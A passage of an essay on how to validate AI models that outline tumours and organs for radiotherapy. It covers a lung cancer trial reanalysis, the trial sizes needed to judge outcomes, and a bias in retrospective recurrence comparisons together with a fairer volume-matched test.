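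The same limitation applies to a reanalysis of a lung cancer trial that the AI side cites in the debate by Hope and colleagues. Investigators outlined the patients' hearts again with AI and found that the original manual outlines might have led to a serious underestimate of the heart dose. This conclusion assumes that the AI outlines were more accurate. Checking which set of doses better predicted later heart problems would test that assumption without treating any outline as the truth.

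Outcomes are closest to what patients care about, but judging a model by them takes far more data. If treatment based on a model's outlines reduced tumour recurrence from 20% to 15%, a randomised trial would need about 900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most changes to an outline would have a smaller effect.

Researchers can test the model more cheaply on old scans, by drawing its outline on the scan from before treatment and checking whether tumours later came back in places the model had marked and the doctor had not. This comparison favours the model, because the treatment followed the doctor's outline and tissue outside it received less radiation. Even an outline enlarged at random would include some of those recurrences. A fairer comparison would enlarge the doctor's outline evenly until it had the same volume as the model's, and count how many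 recurrences fell inside each.
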